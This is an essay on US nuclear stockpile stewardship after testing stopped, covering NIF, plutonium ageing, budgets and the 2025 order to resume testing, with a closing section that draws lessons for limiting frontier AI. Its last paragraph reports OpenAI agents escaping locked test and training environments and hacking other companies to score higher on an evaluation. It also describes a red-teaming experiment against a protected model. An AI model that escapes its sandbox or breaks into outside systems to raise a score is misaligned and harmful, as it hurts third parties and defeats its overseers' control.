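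Running NIF costs about $400 million a year, and the facility is wearing out. Brunton, its director, reports that debris has damaged the final optics and that the laboratory has temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 megajoules. He blames delays in funding for repairs. An upgrade planned for 2032 should raise the fusion yield above 30 megajoules. The problem extends beyond Livermore. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) describes 46 investments that NNSA wants to make in scientific facilities over 20 years, and finds that the agency has not fully assessed what the staff and equipment will cost.

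### What NIF's failure suggested about the warheads

Some weapons scientists saw the missed 2012 ignition deadline as a warning about the whole stockpile. Sharp and Wood-Schultz (2017), both retired from Los Alamos, pointed out that for most of the ignition campaign, scientists had relied on simulations and on experiments with parts of the system. Full experiments came only at the end, and repeatedly showed that the predictions were wrong. The laboratories judge warheads by similar methods, but without the full experiment at the end. Sharp and Wood-Schultz called this an "uncontrolled risk", because if the laboratories were badly mistaken about a weapon, only a nuclear test would reliably reveal it.

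They also questioned how much anyone can learn from a program adjusted to match old tests. The need for the adjustment shows that some of the program's predictions have already failed. Only further experiments can establish whether the adjustment still works after a warhead has changed.

The record of ignition forecasts supports their concern. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, recalled at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that John Nuckolls first estimated in the 1960s that a laser would need about 1,000 joules, but it took two million. Nuckolls had only very simple models, but the forecasts for NIF came from the best programs available. According to Miller, a 1997 review by the National Academy of Sciences said publicly that ignition appeared likely, but a colleague told him that its members privately put the chance at 50%.

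The main reply is that every warhead in the stockpile descends from a design that worked in nuclear tests, whereas nobody had ever made a NIF capsule ignite. The laboratories have to judge how far each warhead has changed since its design was tested. Miller says the approach is valid as long as changes stay close to tested designs and margins are sufficient. This reply is good for a well-preserved warhead from the 1980s but weaker for a warhead with many changes.

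Miller also cites the 2022 ignition success as evidence that the laboratories can solve very complicated problems by combining simulation with experiment. They solved this one with a laser only slightly more powerful than planned, but it took ten years of firing complete capsules, seeing them fail and trying again, which nobody can do with a warhead under a test ban. Ignition is therefore good evidence of the scientists' ability, but it does not remove the risk that Sharp and Wood-Schultz described.

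The failure may even have been useful. Bruce Tarter had wanted NIF partly because designers needed somewhere to learn that they were wrong. In 2012 a new generation of designers, most of whom had never seen a nuclear test, learned this publicly.

### How plutonium ages

Plutonium was a major uncertainty when testing stopped, because people had been making the metal for only about 50 years. When a plutonium atom decays, it emits a helium nucleus and recoils, knocking other atoms out of place. Many of those atoms slip back, but the helium stays in the metal and collects in tiny bubbles. Many experts expected the bubbles to merge into larger holes that would make the metal swell and weaken fairly suddenly.

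To learn how plutonium ages over decades, the laboratories mixed ordinary plutonium with plutonium-238, which decays about 275 times faster. A sample with 5% of its atoms as plutonium-238, for example, would accumulate about 15 years of decay in one year. The method is imperfect because the metal has less time to recover from radiation damage.

The swelling did not appear. In 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore estimated that the pits in most types of weapon would last at least 85 years. JASON reviewed their work and, as quoted by the campaign group SRS Watch, found that most primaries had a minimum lifetime of more than 100 years. SRS Watch gives the average age of today's pits as about 43 years.

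This was probably the programme's most useful result. Without the research, the government would have had to either trust the old pits blindly or build a factory to replace them all.

Questions about plutonium ageing remained after the 2006 estimate. According to JASON, scientists began to see some effects of ageing after 2010. Critics writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) complained that NNSA had cut back its research on the subject. In a letter of November 2019, quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020), JASON reported no "impending issues for the stockpile" but urged the government to restart pit manufacturing quickly as a precaution. NNSA began a ten-year research plan in 2021.

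JASON says in its 2026 summary that the plutonium is ageing slowly and that the changes do not call present performance into question, but it does not give a new lifetime in years. New estimates for each weapon are due by fiscal year 2030. JASON warns that some statistical analyses of old data are risky and need rigorous outside review. The Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* reports that NNSA released the summary in August 2026 but withheld the full study.

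Reis and colleagues acknowledged the most important gap in 2016. Scientists did not have complete data on how aged plutonium behaves when high explosive crushes it, as it would in a weapon. The data were also incomplete at the time of the 2006 estimate, and the delayed Scorpius machine is mainly meant to fill this gap. The finding that plutonium ages well therefore still depends partly on measurements made under less extreme conditions.

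### Designers who have never tested

The planners of 1993 had counted on designers with nuclear test experience to check the new tools before retiring. A designer who was 25 at the time of the last test is now 59. The computers arrived roughly on time, but DARHT's second accelerator and NIF came about 16 years after the last test, and NIF achieved ignition 30 years after it. The machine for photographing plutonium will arrive when almost all of the test veterans have retired.

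Miller now considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories. He asks whether the people who judge the weapons understand what they do not know, which was Batzel's worry in 1977. But he does not think a few nuclear tests would help, because they would probably succeed and might make the designers even more confident. A large programme of difficult new designs, with permission to fail, would teach humility, but he considers it unnecessary and too expensive. He estimates that the 1985 testing budget would be $1.65 billion in today's money, and thinks the actual cost of returning to that level of testing would be higher.

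He has also changed what he concludes from the small number of nuclear tests each type of warhead had. In 1987 he gave this as a reason to keep testing. In 2025 he uses the same fact to argue that "nuclear weapons were never certified by nuclear tests" and that confidence had always rested on expert judgement, informed by calculations, experiments and margins. He adds that tests revealed little about what happened inside a device, because its dense materials kept most of the information from getting out.

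Both arguments are reasonable, but they cannot both be as strong as Miller has claimed. If tests were often less important than other evidence, the laboratories overstated their case for testing for four decades, but if tests were as necessary as he said in 1987, something must have replaced them. He would say the new tools have, because they provide knowledge that did not exist then. In 1992 he told Congress that it would be imprudent to accept further limits on testing until the laboratories had found ways to meet their responsibilities without tests, and he now concludes that they have.

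### Did the substitute do the job?

Stockpile stewardship has probably worked for the warheads the United States already had when testing stopped. The laboratories learned how long plutonium lasts, explained results that had puzzled designers since the 1960s and found no problem that they thought required a test. Even some of the programme's opponents accept that it works as science. Prager and Córdova Carrizales (2026), in *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?*, argue that the United States learns more about nuclear explosions this way than it did from testing, and that this is why other countries may feel threatened. However, no one has exploded a 40-year-old warhead, so the conclusion that the weapons would work rests on the judgement of the people who maintain them.

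It is much less clear that the job required a programme of this size. Prager and Córdova Carrizales report a typical standard of 90% confidence that a warhead's yield will be within 10% of the intended figure. They doubt that any enemy would be less deterred if the laboratories missed this standard. They also cite a National Academy of Sciences finding that the reliability of existing weapons depended entirely on the non-nuclear parts, which engineers can test as often as they like. This is a serious argument for a smaller programme, but it depends on the nuclear parts staying in good condition, and scientists needed research on ageing to confirm this.

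Inspection, plutonium research, mock implosions and computing all bear directly on whether an old warhead still works. The case for NIF is weaker. Its experiments gave the laboratories data on materials at extreme pressures, but the directors had vouched for the stockpile every year for more than 25 years before the laser achieved ignition. Ignition was therefore not essential for maintaining those weapons, though it may help certify new ones.

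NIF did help to recruit and keep scientists. Miller calls it a "magnet" for talented people, and Prager and Córdova Carrizales count about 8,100 scientists and 13,200 engineers in the programme as a whole. Keeping such people was an official aim from the beginning, and the annual assessment depends on their judgement. These are reasons to employ them, but they set no upper limit on how many the laboratories need, and no outside body has worked out how far the programme could shrink before confidence in the weapons fell.

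## The bargain without a treaty, 2000–2026

In October 1999 the Senate rejected the test ban treaty that had justified Stockpile Stewardship, but neither side of the bargain used the defeat as a reason to back out. The laboratory directors kept reporting each year that they did not need a nuclear test. Every president continued the moratorium, including George W. Bush, who opposed the treaty.

One of Clinton's promises, an annual assessment of the weapons, began as presidential policy, and Congress made it a legal duty in 2002. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the assessments now go to Congress as well as to the president.

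The halt to testing had a much weaker legal basis. The 1992 law prohibited American tests after September 1996 only until another country tested. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, so the prohibition lapsed before the Senate voted on the treaty. Since then the moratorium has depended mainly on presidential policy.

The government also let its ability to resume testing decline. Clinton had at first wanted DOE to be able to test within six months. The current goal is to be able to conduct a simple test, with few instruments, of an existing weapon within 36 months. NNSA has had no separate budget for test readiness since fiscal year 2010. The National Academies concluded in 2012 that meeting environmental and safety rules would take longer than restoring the equipment, although a president could waive those rules by declaring a national emergency.

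### Spending after the vote

The table shows budgets for nuclear weapons activities, adjusted to 2026 prices using consumer price inflation and rounded. The categories have changed over the years, so small differences mean little.

| Fiscal year | Amount at the time | In 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Cold War average | Just over $4 billion, in 1997 prices | $8–9 billion |
| 1995 | $3.2 billion | $7 billion |
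| 1998 | $4.2 billion | $9 billion |
| 2000 (request) | $4.5 billion | $9 billion |
| 2010 | $6.4 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | $19.1 billion | $20 billion |
| 2026 | $24.3 billion | $24 billion |
| 2027 (request) | $27.4 billion | $27 billion |

By 2000, spending had recovered from its 1995 low to roughly the Cold War average, and the latest request is about three times that average. *White House proposes largest warhead spending increase since Reagan* (Los Alamos Study Group, 2025) gives a similar benchmark, a 1962 budget of $9.0 billion, evidently in modern prices.

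Funding therefore outlasted the treaty, but most of the recent growth has little to do with replacing nuclear tests. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) breaks down the 2027 request. The research account, which pays for certification, subcritical experiments and plutonium studies, would get $4.6 billion, about a sixth of the total. Almost twice as much, $8.8 billion, would go to modernising the factories that make plutonium pits and other parts. A further $6.5 billion would pay for work on the warheads, including seven simultaneous modernisation programmes.

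In 1999 Greg Mello called the original programme a payoff for the test ban. In Los Alamos Study Group's *Trump's budget proposes "a historic investment" in nuclear warheads* (2026), he described the 2027 request as a payoff to contractors, the military and Congress. This is a different charge, because by 2026 nobody was asking the laboratories to support a treaty. If spending can triple when no test ban needs their support, the ban was never the only reason for it. Old factories, rivalry with Russia and China, and members of Congress with weapons plants in their states would probably have kept the budget high anyway.

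The 2027 figure is still a request. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee proposed $22.1 billion, about a fifth less, and pointed out that NNSA had $2.6 billion uncommitted. The Department of Energy nevertheless plans to request more each year, up to $29.7 billion in 2031.

### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

After the treaty's defeat, the laboratories asked for the chance to design new warheads, which they had lost in the 1990s. They did not use the defeat to campaign for more tests.

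The Reliable Replacement Warhead programme began with a small sum in the fiscal year 2005 budget. Its main sponsor in Congress was David Hobson, an Ohio Republican who had opposed a plan for a nuclear weapon to attack deep bunkers. The laboratories would replace Cold War warheads with designs that were easier to make, safer to handle and more tolerant of small changes, rather than repair the old ones indefinitely. Missiles now carried fewer warheads, so a new design could be heavier and have a larger margin.

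Livermore and Los Alamos competed for the first design, a warhead for submarine missiles. In March 2007 NNSA chose Livermore's, largely because it was closer to a device the laboratory had tested before 1992. Supporters argued that larger margins would make the country less likely to ever need another test. Critics answered that replacing well-tested warheads with an untested one could make a test more likely, because a future president or general might refuse to rely on the new warhead until it had been tested.

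The laboratories had also weakened the case for urgency with their 2006 finding that plutonium pits were ageing well. JASON reviewed the plans in 2007 and concluded that the laboratories needed to do more work before anyone could be sure of certifying the new warhead without a test. That December Congress refused to pay for further development, and President Obama ended the programme in 2009.

The episode suggests that technical judgement alone did not determine the laboratories' advice. In 1997 Bruce Tarter, Livermore's director, told Senator Kyl he doubted that anyone could certify a new warhead without testing. Ten years later Livermore was offering to do so. Better computers and Livermore's choice of a design close to a tested one explain some of the change. The prospect of designing weapons again, when most of the people who had done it were nearing retirement, probably also made the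 laboratory more optimistic.

### Votes for modernisation in 2010

In April 2010 the United States and Russia signed New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. The treaty did not restrict nuclear testing or the laboratories' work. But it needed 67 votes in the Senate, and Republicans made the state of the weapons complex part of the debate.

In May 2010, ten former laboratory directors wrote a letter expressing concern about the Obama administration's new nuclear policy, which gave a "strong preference" to refurbishing old warheads or reusing their parts over making replacement nuclear components. Senator John McCain cited the letter on 15 July, when the three sitting directors appeared before the Armed Services Committee. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supported the treaty, quoted their replies in *National Labs* (2010), its report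 on the day's hearings. George Miller of Livermore called his predecessors' concern "obviously legitimate" but the situation "a workable one". Michael Anastasio of Los Alamos said the policy still let the laboratories study the best technical approach for each warhead.

The directors were more enthusiastic about funding. They told the senators that NNSA's funding had fallen every year since 2006, and praised a request to raise it by 13%. They warned that later governments would have to continue the increases, because most of the growth in the administration's ten-year plan came in 2016 or after. Miller added that an agreed long-term plan was very important for keeping staff, so a failure to approve the treaty could harm the laboratories.

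Kyl, who had questioned the directors about the CTBT in 1997, led the Republican negotiations. In November the administration raised its ten-year plan for the weapons complex to about $85 billion, and in December the three directors wrote that they were very pleased with it. Lamar Alexander, whose state of Tennessee has the main uranium plant, supported the treaty after Obama promised in writing to pay for modernisation. The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, with Kyl voting against.

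This exchange was more open than the one in the 1990s. As in 1963, the laboratories received much of the money, but the government was trying to win over undecided senators. The directors' endorsement made the offer credible because they could tell the senators whether the offer was enough.

The split between former and sitting directors is harder to interpret. The sitting directors had budgets at stake and were less critical of the government than people who no longer depended on it, which fits the payoff charge. But they also knew more about current work than their predecessors, and they had not changed their advice on whether a smaller arsenal would be safe. The two groups mainly disagreed about how much freedom the laboratories needed to replace nuclear components. Spending caps that Congress adopted in 2011 cut into the plan almost immediately, although budgets later rose well beyond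 it.

### "On an equal basis"

On 29 October 2025 (30 October in South Korea), shortly before meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, there, President Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War, his administration's name for the Department of Defense, to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". He gave other countries' testing programmes as the reason and said the process would begin immediately.

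It was unclear what Trump had ordered. In the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Pentagon tests missiles, while DOE is responsible for nuclear explosions. Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion. Lewis therefore thought at first that Trump might mean missile tests, but the United States was already conducting those regularly.

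Senior officials gave different explanations. Vice President Vance said that the arsenal worked properly but that the country had to "keep on top of it". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that resuming testing was a responsible way to make sure the weapons worked. On 2 November, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Fox News that the planned tests would check the other parts of a weapon and were "not nuclear explosions" (Losey 2025, *Experts*). Asked whether people in Nevada should expect a mushroom cloud, he told them not to worry.

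The question remained open after Wright's answer. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a Senate panel that the administration was still working out how to implement the order. According to Navy Times (2026), he did not rule out full-scale underground explosions. In May Wright said that there was no technical need for an explosive test but that the president might want one for "other reasons".

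In December 2025 The Washington Times (2025) reported that the annual defence bill would allow the Pentagon to resume underground tests, while Representative Dina Titus of Nevada said in *Rep. Titus Statement on Passage of the FY26 National Defense Authorization Act* that the same bill contained provisions to block Trump's plans. The newspaper relied on a clause that lifts the ban if a foreign country tests. The clause's wording matches the 1992 law, so the bill seems to have repeated an old condition rather than given new permission. In 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked NNSA for a briefing on its readiness to conduct an explosive test, but ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026) found no money for such a test in the 2027 request.

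As of early December 2026, the United States had not conducted a nuclear explosion since 1992. GAO wrote in July that the country was observing the moratorium, and on 9 October Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, still described Trump's order as a threat. The underground explosion in Nevada on 30 September used chemical explosives, as NNSA announced that day. The laboratories also continue subcritical experiments there. They had carried out 34 by August 2025, and NNSA wants to reach three a year by the end of the decade.

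However, outside scrutiny of the site has become harder. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reports that NNSA's independent safety board has complained to Congress about restrictions on its access to records, including schedules of highly hazardous activities. The restrictions leave the public with one less independent check on the site, though they are not evidence of a secret test.

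### What the laboratories say now

The directors' formal position has not changed since the order. Senators Jacky Rosen of Nevada and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico wrote to the president in November 2025 that the directors had said for decades, and again that year under Trump, that the stockpile did not require explosive testing (Rosen and Heinrich, 2025). Both senators had local reasons to care, since Nevada has the test site and New Mexico has two of the laboratories.

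In May 2026 Wright told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the laboratory leaders and the head of Strategic Command had again certified the stockpile without explosive tests. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported his testimony and that of Brandon Williams, NNSA's administrator. Williams agreed that there was no technical need to test but said the question also had geopolitical and political sides, which were for the president to judge. At his confirmation hearing in April 2025, Williams had said that he "would not advise testing" (Liang, 2025, *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*).

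Military advice has been similar. Several Republicans questioned Admiral Richard Correll, Trump's choice to lead Strategic Command, the week of the order. Two of them, Tom Cotton and Tim Sheehy, spoke in favour of resuming tests, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Correll defended the existing programme. In March 2026, as commander, he again endorsed the finding that the weapons were safe and reliable.

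In 1995 the directors could probably have stopped a zero-yield ban by saying that tests were necessary. Wright and Williams have separated the technical question that the directors answer from a political one outside their remit. If the directors now report that tests are unnecessary, supporters of testing lose a strong argument, but a president can still order a test as a signal to Russia or China.

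### The accusations against Russia and China

Trump's phrase "on an equal basis" implies that other countries are testing. The State Department has said since 2019 that Russia conducted experiments that produced some nuclear yield. In early 2026 the United States also accused China of setting off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. Russia and China deny the charges.

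In the Arms Control Association speech *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Kimball says that nobody has independently confirmed the accusations. Seismic data on the 2020 event from the treaty's monitoring network and other civilian stations are inconclusive. At very low yields, the instruments may be unable to distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one or a small earthquake.

These disputes are harder to settle because the CTBT's short-notice inspections are available only once the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named countries. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Opponents warned in 1999 that the United States could not verify compliance with the treaty, but the Senate's rejection of it helped prevent inspections that might have resolved a charge like the one against China.

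Governments could still agree on site visits without the treaty. Kimball proposed voluntary measures at the former test sites to show that no country is conducting small nuclear explosions. In October 2026, Atwood and Winkie reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pressing for such visits with China.

Even if the accusations are true, the United States does not necessarily need tests of the same size. In 1995 JASON studied explosions of up to 100 tons and found that they would do little to maintain the American stockpile. Matching Russia and China at very low yields would therefore be mainly a political response. The laboratories might learn more from a full-scale test, but it would go well beyond what Washington accuses either country of doing.

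### The case for testing again

Supporters of testing give different reasons. Some think only an explosion can show whether ageing warheads still work. In 2024 Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, wanted to test new weapons to keep the United States technically ahead of Russia and China combined. In 2020 some officials thought a test could help push both countries into arms control talks. More recently, Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, called for tests to find out whether modern technology would survive a nuclear attack (Bolt 2026, *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear*).

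Luckey's proposal is closest to the old effects tests. An underground explosion could expose electronics to radiation, as Diamond Sculls did in 1972, but it could not reproduce the electromagnetic pulse that a high-altitude explosion would send across a whole region. The Limited Test Ban Treaty has prohibited high-altitude explosions since 1963.

Mark Schneider charges that vested interests at the laboratories bias their annual assessments. An older charge was the opposite, that the laboratories exaggerated the need for tests to protect their work. Stockpile Stewardship pays for their computers, lasers and scientists, and a director who asked for a test would be admitting that the programme had failed at its main job. A test that went badly could also discredit decades of reassuring reports.

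The charge is worth taking seriously, but the argument about money is weaker than the one about reputation. Miller's figure for the 1985 testing budget, $1.65 billion in today's prices, is about 6% of the 2027 weapons request. Even if a new testing programme cost several times as much, Congress could pay for it without closing the laboratories' other facilities, which designers would still need to interpret the test results. The laboratories might well end up with more money. Correll and Williams, who have no careers in weapons science to protect, have reached the same conclusion, although both rely heavily on what the laboratories tell them. A new outside review, which Miller also wants, would answer Schneider better than another annual assessment.

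The main argument against all these proposals is that renewed testing would help America's rivals more than the United States. The United States has conducted more than half of the world's nuclear tests and has better computers for using the results. If it resumed testing, Russia and China would probably follow, and could learn things they cannot learn under the moratorium. Isidor Rabi made the same argument to Eisenhower in 1957.

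The argument is strongest for China, which has conducted only 45 tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States. It is weaker for Russia, which inherited the results of 715 Soviet tests. It would also be somewhat weaker if either country were already learning a great deal from secret explosions. But very small explosions are a poor substitute for full-scale tests of new warheads, and an American test would give China a reason to conduct full-scale tests openly.

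### Does stewardship help to sustain the moratorium?

The programme has probably made the moratorium easier to keep. In 1992 the laboratory directors were still arguing for tests. When Republican senators pressed for tests in 2025, Correll and Trump's energy secretary could both point to the programme as a working alternative. A president who ordered a test now would be going against the published conclusions of his own officials.

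Stockpile Stewardship is one of several things holding the moratorium in place. Testing would also be unpopular in Nevada, take up to three years to prepare and could set off a new round of tests abroad. No US president responded to North Korea's six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 by resuming testing. These other reasons might have been enough without such an expensive programme, particularly in the first decade, when the warheads were younger and many of the people who had tested them were still working.

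The greater risk may come from how NNSA spends its growing budget. JASON's 1995 endorsement assumed no new designs, and stewardship is most convincing for warheads close to tested ones. Williams now says NNSA is rebuilding the weapons complex to produce a "more diverse, flexible, and effective deterrent". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* finds signs of three novel weapons in the agency's budget, including one that is probably a bomb for destroying deep bunkers. A Senate Armed Services Committee bill would authorise up to two new or modified weapons.

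Some analysts worry that new designs could lead to demands for explosive tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. The laboratories can reduce that risk by reusing tested primaries and keeping large margins, as Livermore tried to do in 2007. But the further a new warhead departs from the old designs, the less evidence the 1,054 past tests provide about it, and the harder it will be for a director to certify it without asking for another test.

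## What the case suggests for AI developers facing an agreement

The weapons laboratories accepted an end to testing after the government offered them other work. Governments that wanted to limit advanced artificial intelligence would face similar organisations in the frontier AI developers, the companies and agencies that train the most capable models. An agreement would restrict the developers' main work, and governments would need their technical knowledge to write it. No such international agreement exists yet, but during 2026 the leaders of several developers proposed limits themselves, which the laboratory directors of the Cold War hardly ever did.

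### The work that limits would restrict

Developers usually train a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems and is rewarded when it succeeds. The largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips, so the simplest limit is a ceiling on computing power. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes such a ceiling and expects models to keep improving beneath it, because developers would find better data and more efficient methods.

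An agreement might also restrict automated AI research, in which models help to build their successors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that this could lead to recursive self-improvement, with models building more powerful versions of themselves without human involvement. Automated research would be harder to regulate than large training runs, because an inspector would need to know how much of the design work the models had done.

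Most of this work takes place in companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Governments could also run their own programmes, and some American proposals are modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project. A state programme would be much closer to Los Alamos, because a government could redirect the programme's staff by changing its budget. A government needs a law to restrict a company, and the company can lobby against that law.

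Companies could probably keep selling their existing models. Finke expects an agreement to allow unrestricted use of systems at least as powerful as today's. The weapons laboratories also kept their existing warheads when testing stopped, but those warheads brought in no revenue while in storage.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for guidance on AI. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the research, and that experts disagree about the risks.

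Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The same reasoning applies to Stockpile Stewardship. The laboratories' experience shows which terms mattered to organisations that were about to lose their main activity, but the same terms may not satisfy a company with customers and shareholders.

One of the failures in Hatz's review is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international organisation. According to one work it covers, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to make American dominance permanent. A ceiling just above the leading AI models could look equally unfair to a country or company still catching up.

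The history of verification is more encouraging. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest monitoring system for each main type of nuclear agreement had no known major failures, although weaker predecessors had missed serious violations. Seismometers can't detect a training run as they can a nuclear test, so Baker proposes monitoring through mechanisms built into the most advanced chips. Baker thinks the main difficulties would then be no worse than those governments overcame in nuclear arms control, provided that engineers develop inspection methods that protect companies' secrets and governments start with a limited system they can expand.

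The developers' own engineers could do some of this work, as Livermore's scientists did when they studied how to detect underground tests.

### A stewardship-style offer

The offer in this table is an inference from the terms of the 1990s, applied to AI.

| Stockpile Stewardship | Possible equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Research on ageing warheads | Paid research on safety, evaluation and verification | Some of it may also make models more capable |
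| Lasers, X-ray machines and supercomputers | Secure computing facilities, open to inspectors | The same chips could train a prohibited model |
| Money to keep experienced designers | Long-term posts for researchers | Other developers can hire them |
| A yearly report from each laboratory director | Regular reports from outside evaluators | Evaluators need access to company secrets |
| Withdrawal if a critical weapon fails | Agreed conditions for raising the limit | Developers profit if the conditions are easy to meet |

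The closest equivalent to maintaining tested warheads would be studying, securing and monitoring existing models. Researchers could look for dangerous behaviour and test ways to prevent it without training larger models. They would eventually face a problem like the weapons designers' because some dangers may appear only in models more capable than those they could study. Investing in safety can also increase risk, at least in a theoretical model by Stafford and colleagues that Hatz describes, because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

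Conditions for resuming would be the hardest part to write. Finke examined earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found none that specified which achievements would end it. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

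Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long. If a country outside the agreement began to build one, the members would have time to respond. A simple American nuclear test would take up to 36 months to prepare, but an AI developer that kept its chips and staff could resume much faster, so its preparations would be a bigger threat to an agreement.

A condition also needs a test that developers cannot easily pass without solving the problem. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers. None succeeded in all ten test cases, but when the public could try, several people did so within five days. A government that had relied on the original result would have raised the limit too early.

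AI developers would also have different incentives from the weapons laboratories. A laboratory director's report that Stockpile Stewardship was working supported the halt to testing, whereas a developer's report that its safety research was working would support ending the limit. The developer would therefore have a commercial reason to declare success, so its assurance should carry less weight than a laboratory director's.

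### Staff and leaders who want limits

Within the weapons programme, support for a test ban came mostly from people who did not run a laboratory, such as the Los Alamos scientists who wrote to Eisenhower in 1957. In AI, some senior managers have also given their support publicly. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Within a few days, Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324. They included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

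The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to prepare for future coordination and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Signing the letter therefore required little of a developer's managers. The letter is good evidence that many employees are worried, but weaker evidence that they would accept a limit on their own projects.

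That September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

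Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Edward Teller made a similar argument about the Soviet Union. Amodei's argument, like Teller's, may be sincere and also suit the organisation he runs. The main difference is that Amodei draws a more moderate conclusion and wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presented the limits as a way to preserve human control while still building smarter systems. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved, but only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) noted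 that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The companies' concessions so far are better evidence than their proposals. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended). The company also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. That wait is a real restriction, but it is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei suggested for the law.

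### Whether the proposals protect the leaders

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also reports a cool response outside Anthropic. Sacks's charge resembles the older suspicion that the weapons laboratories gave technical advice that protected their own work, except that AI developers are suspected of supporting limits because they would profit from them.

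Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow, and objected to letting the industry regulate itself. A large company can afford evaluators and lengthy tests more easily than a small one can. If the rules made it hard for newcomers to reach the frontier, established developers could keep their customers with less effort.

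But a limit could also hurt the leaders. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If a fixed ceiling stopped the leaders today and their rivals kept improving at their current rate, the rivals would reach it in about seven months. The leaders would then have to compete on price and service. Whether a limit protects them depends on its design, especially whether it rises and who is allowed to approach it.

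In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI, who have no stake in the companies, also called on developers to agree on a framework for pacing. Their request shows that support for slowing down does not come only from companies that might profit, though it does not prove that Amodei's motives are pure. Karpf's objection applies here too, because a framework that the developers wrote for themselves would still need outside enforcement.

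### Rivals who would continue

In the 1990s, Los Alamos did not have to fear that an American competitor would take over nuclear testing if Los Alamos stopped, because the government controlled the test site and a ban would have stopped Livermore as well. AI developers do not have this protection. If only one of them slows down, the others can take its customers and hire its researchers.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. A developer might race even if it sincerely preferred that everyone slow down, because slowing down alone would only put it behind.

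OpenAI's experience supports this account. In July the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the incident forced the company to pause training. OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and later said the pause had "a real competitive cost". It then argued that shared rules were needed to keep cautious developers from falling behind.

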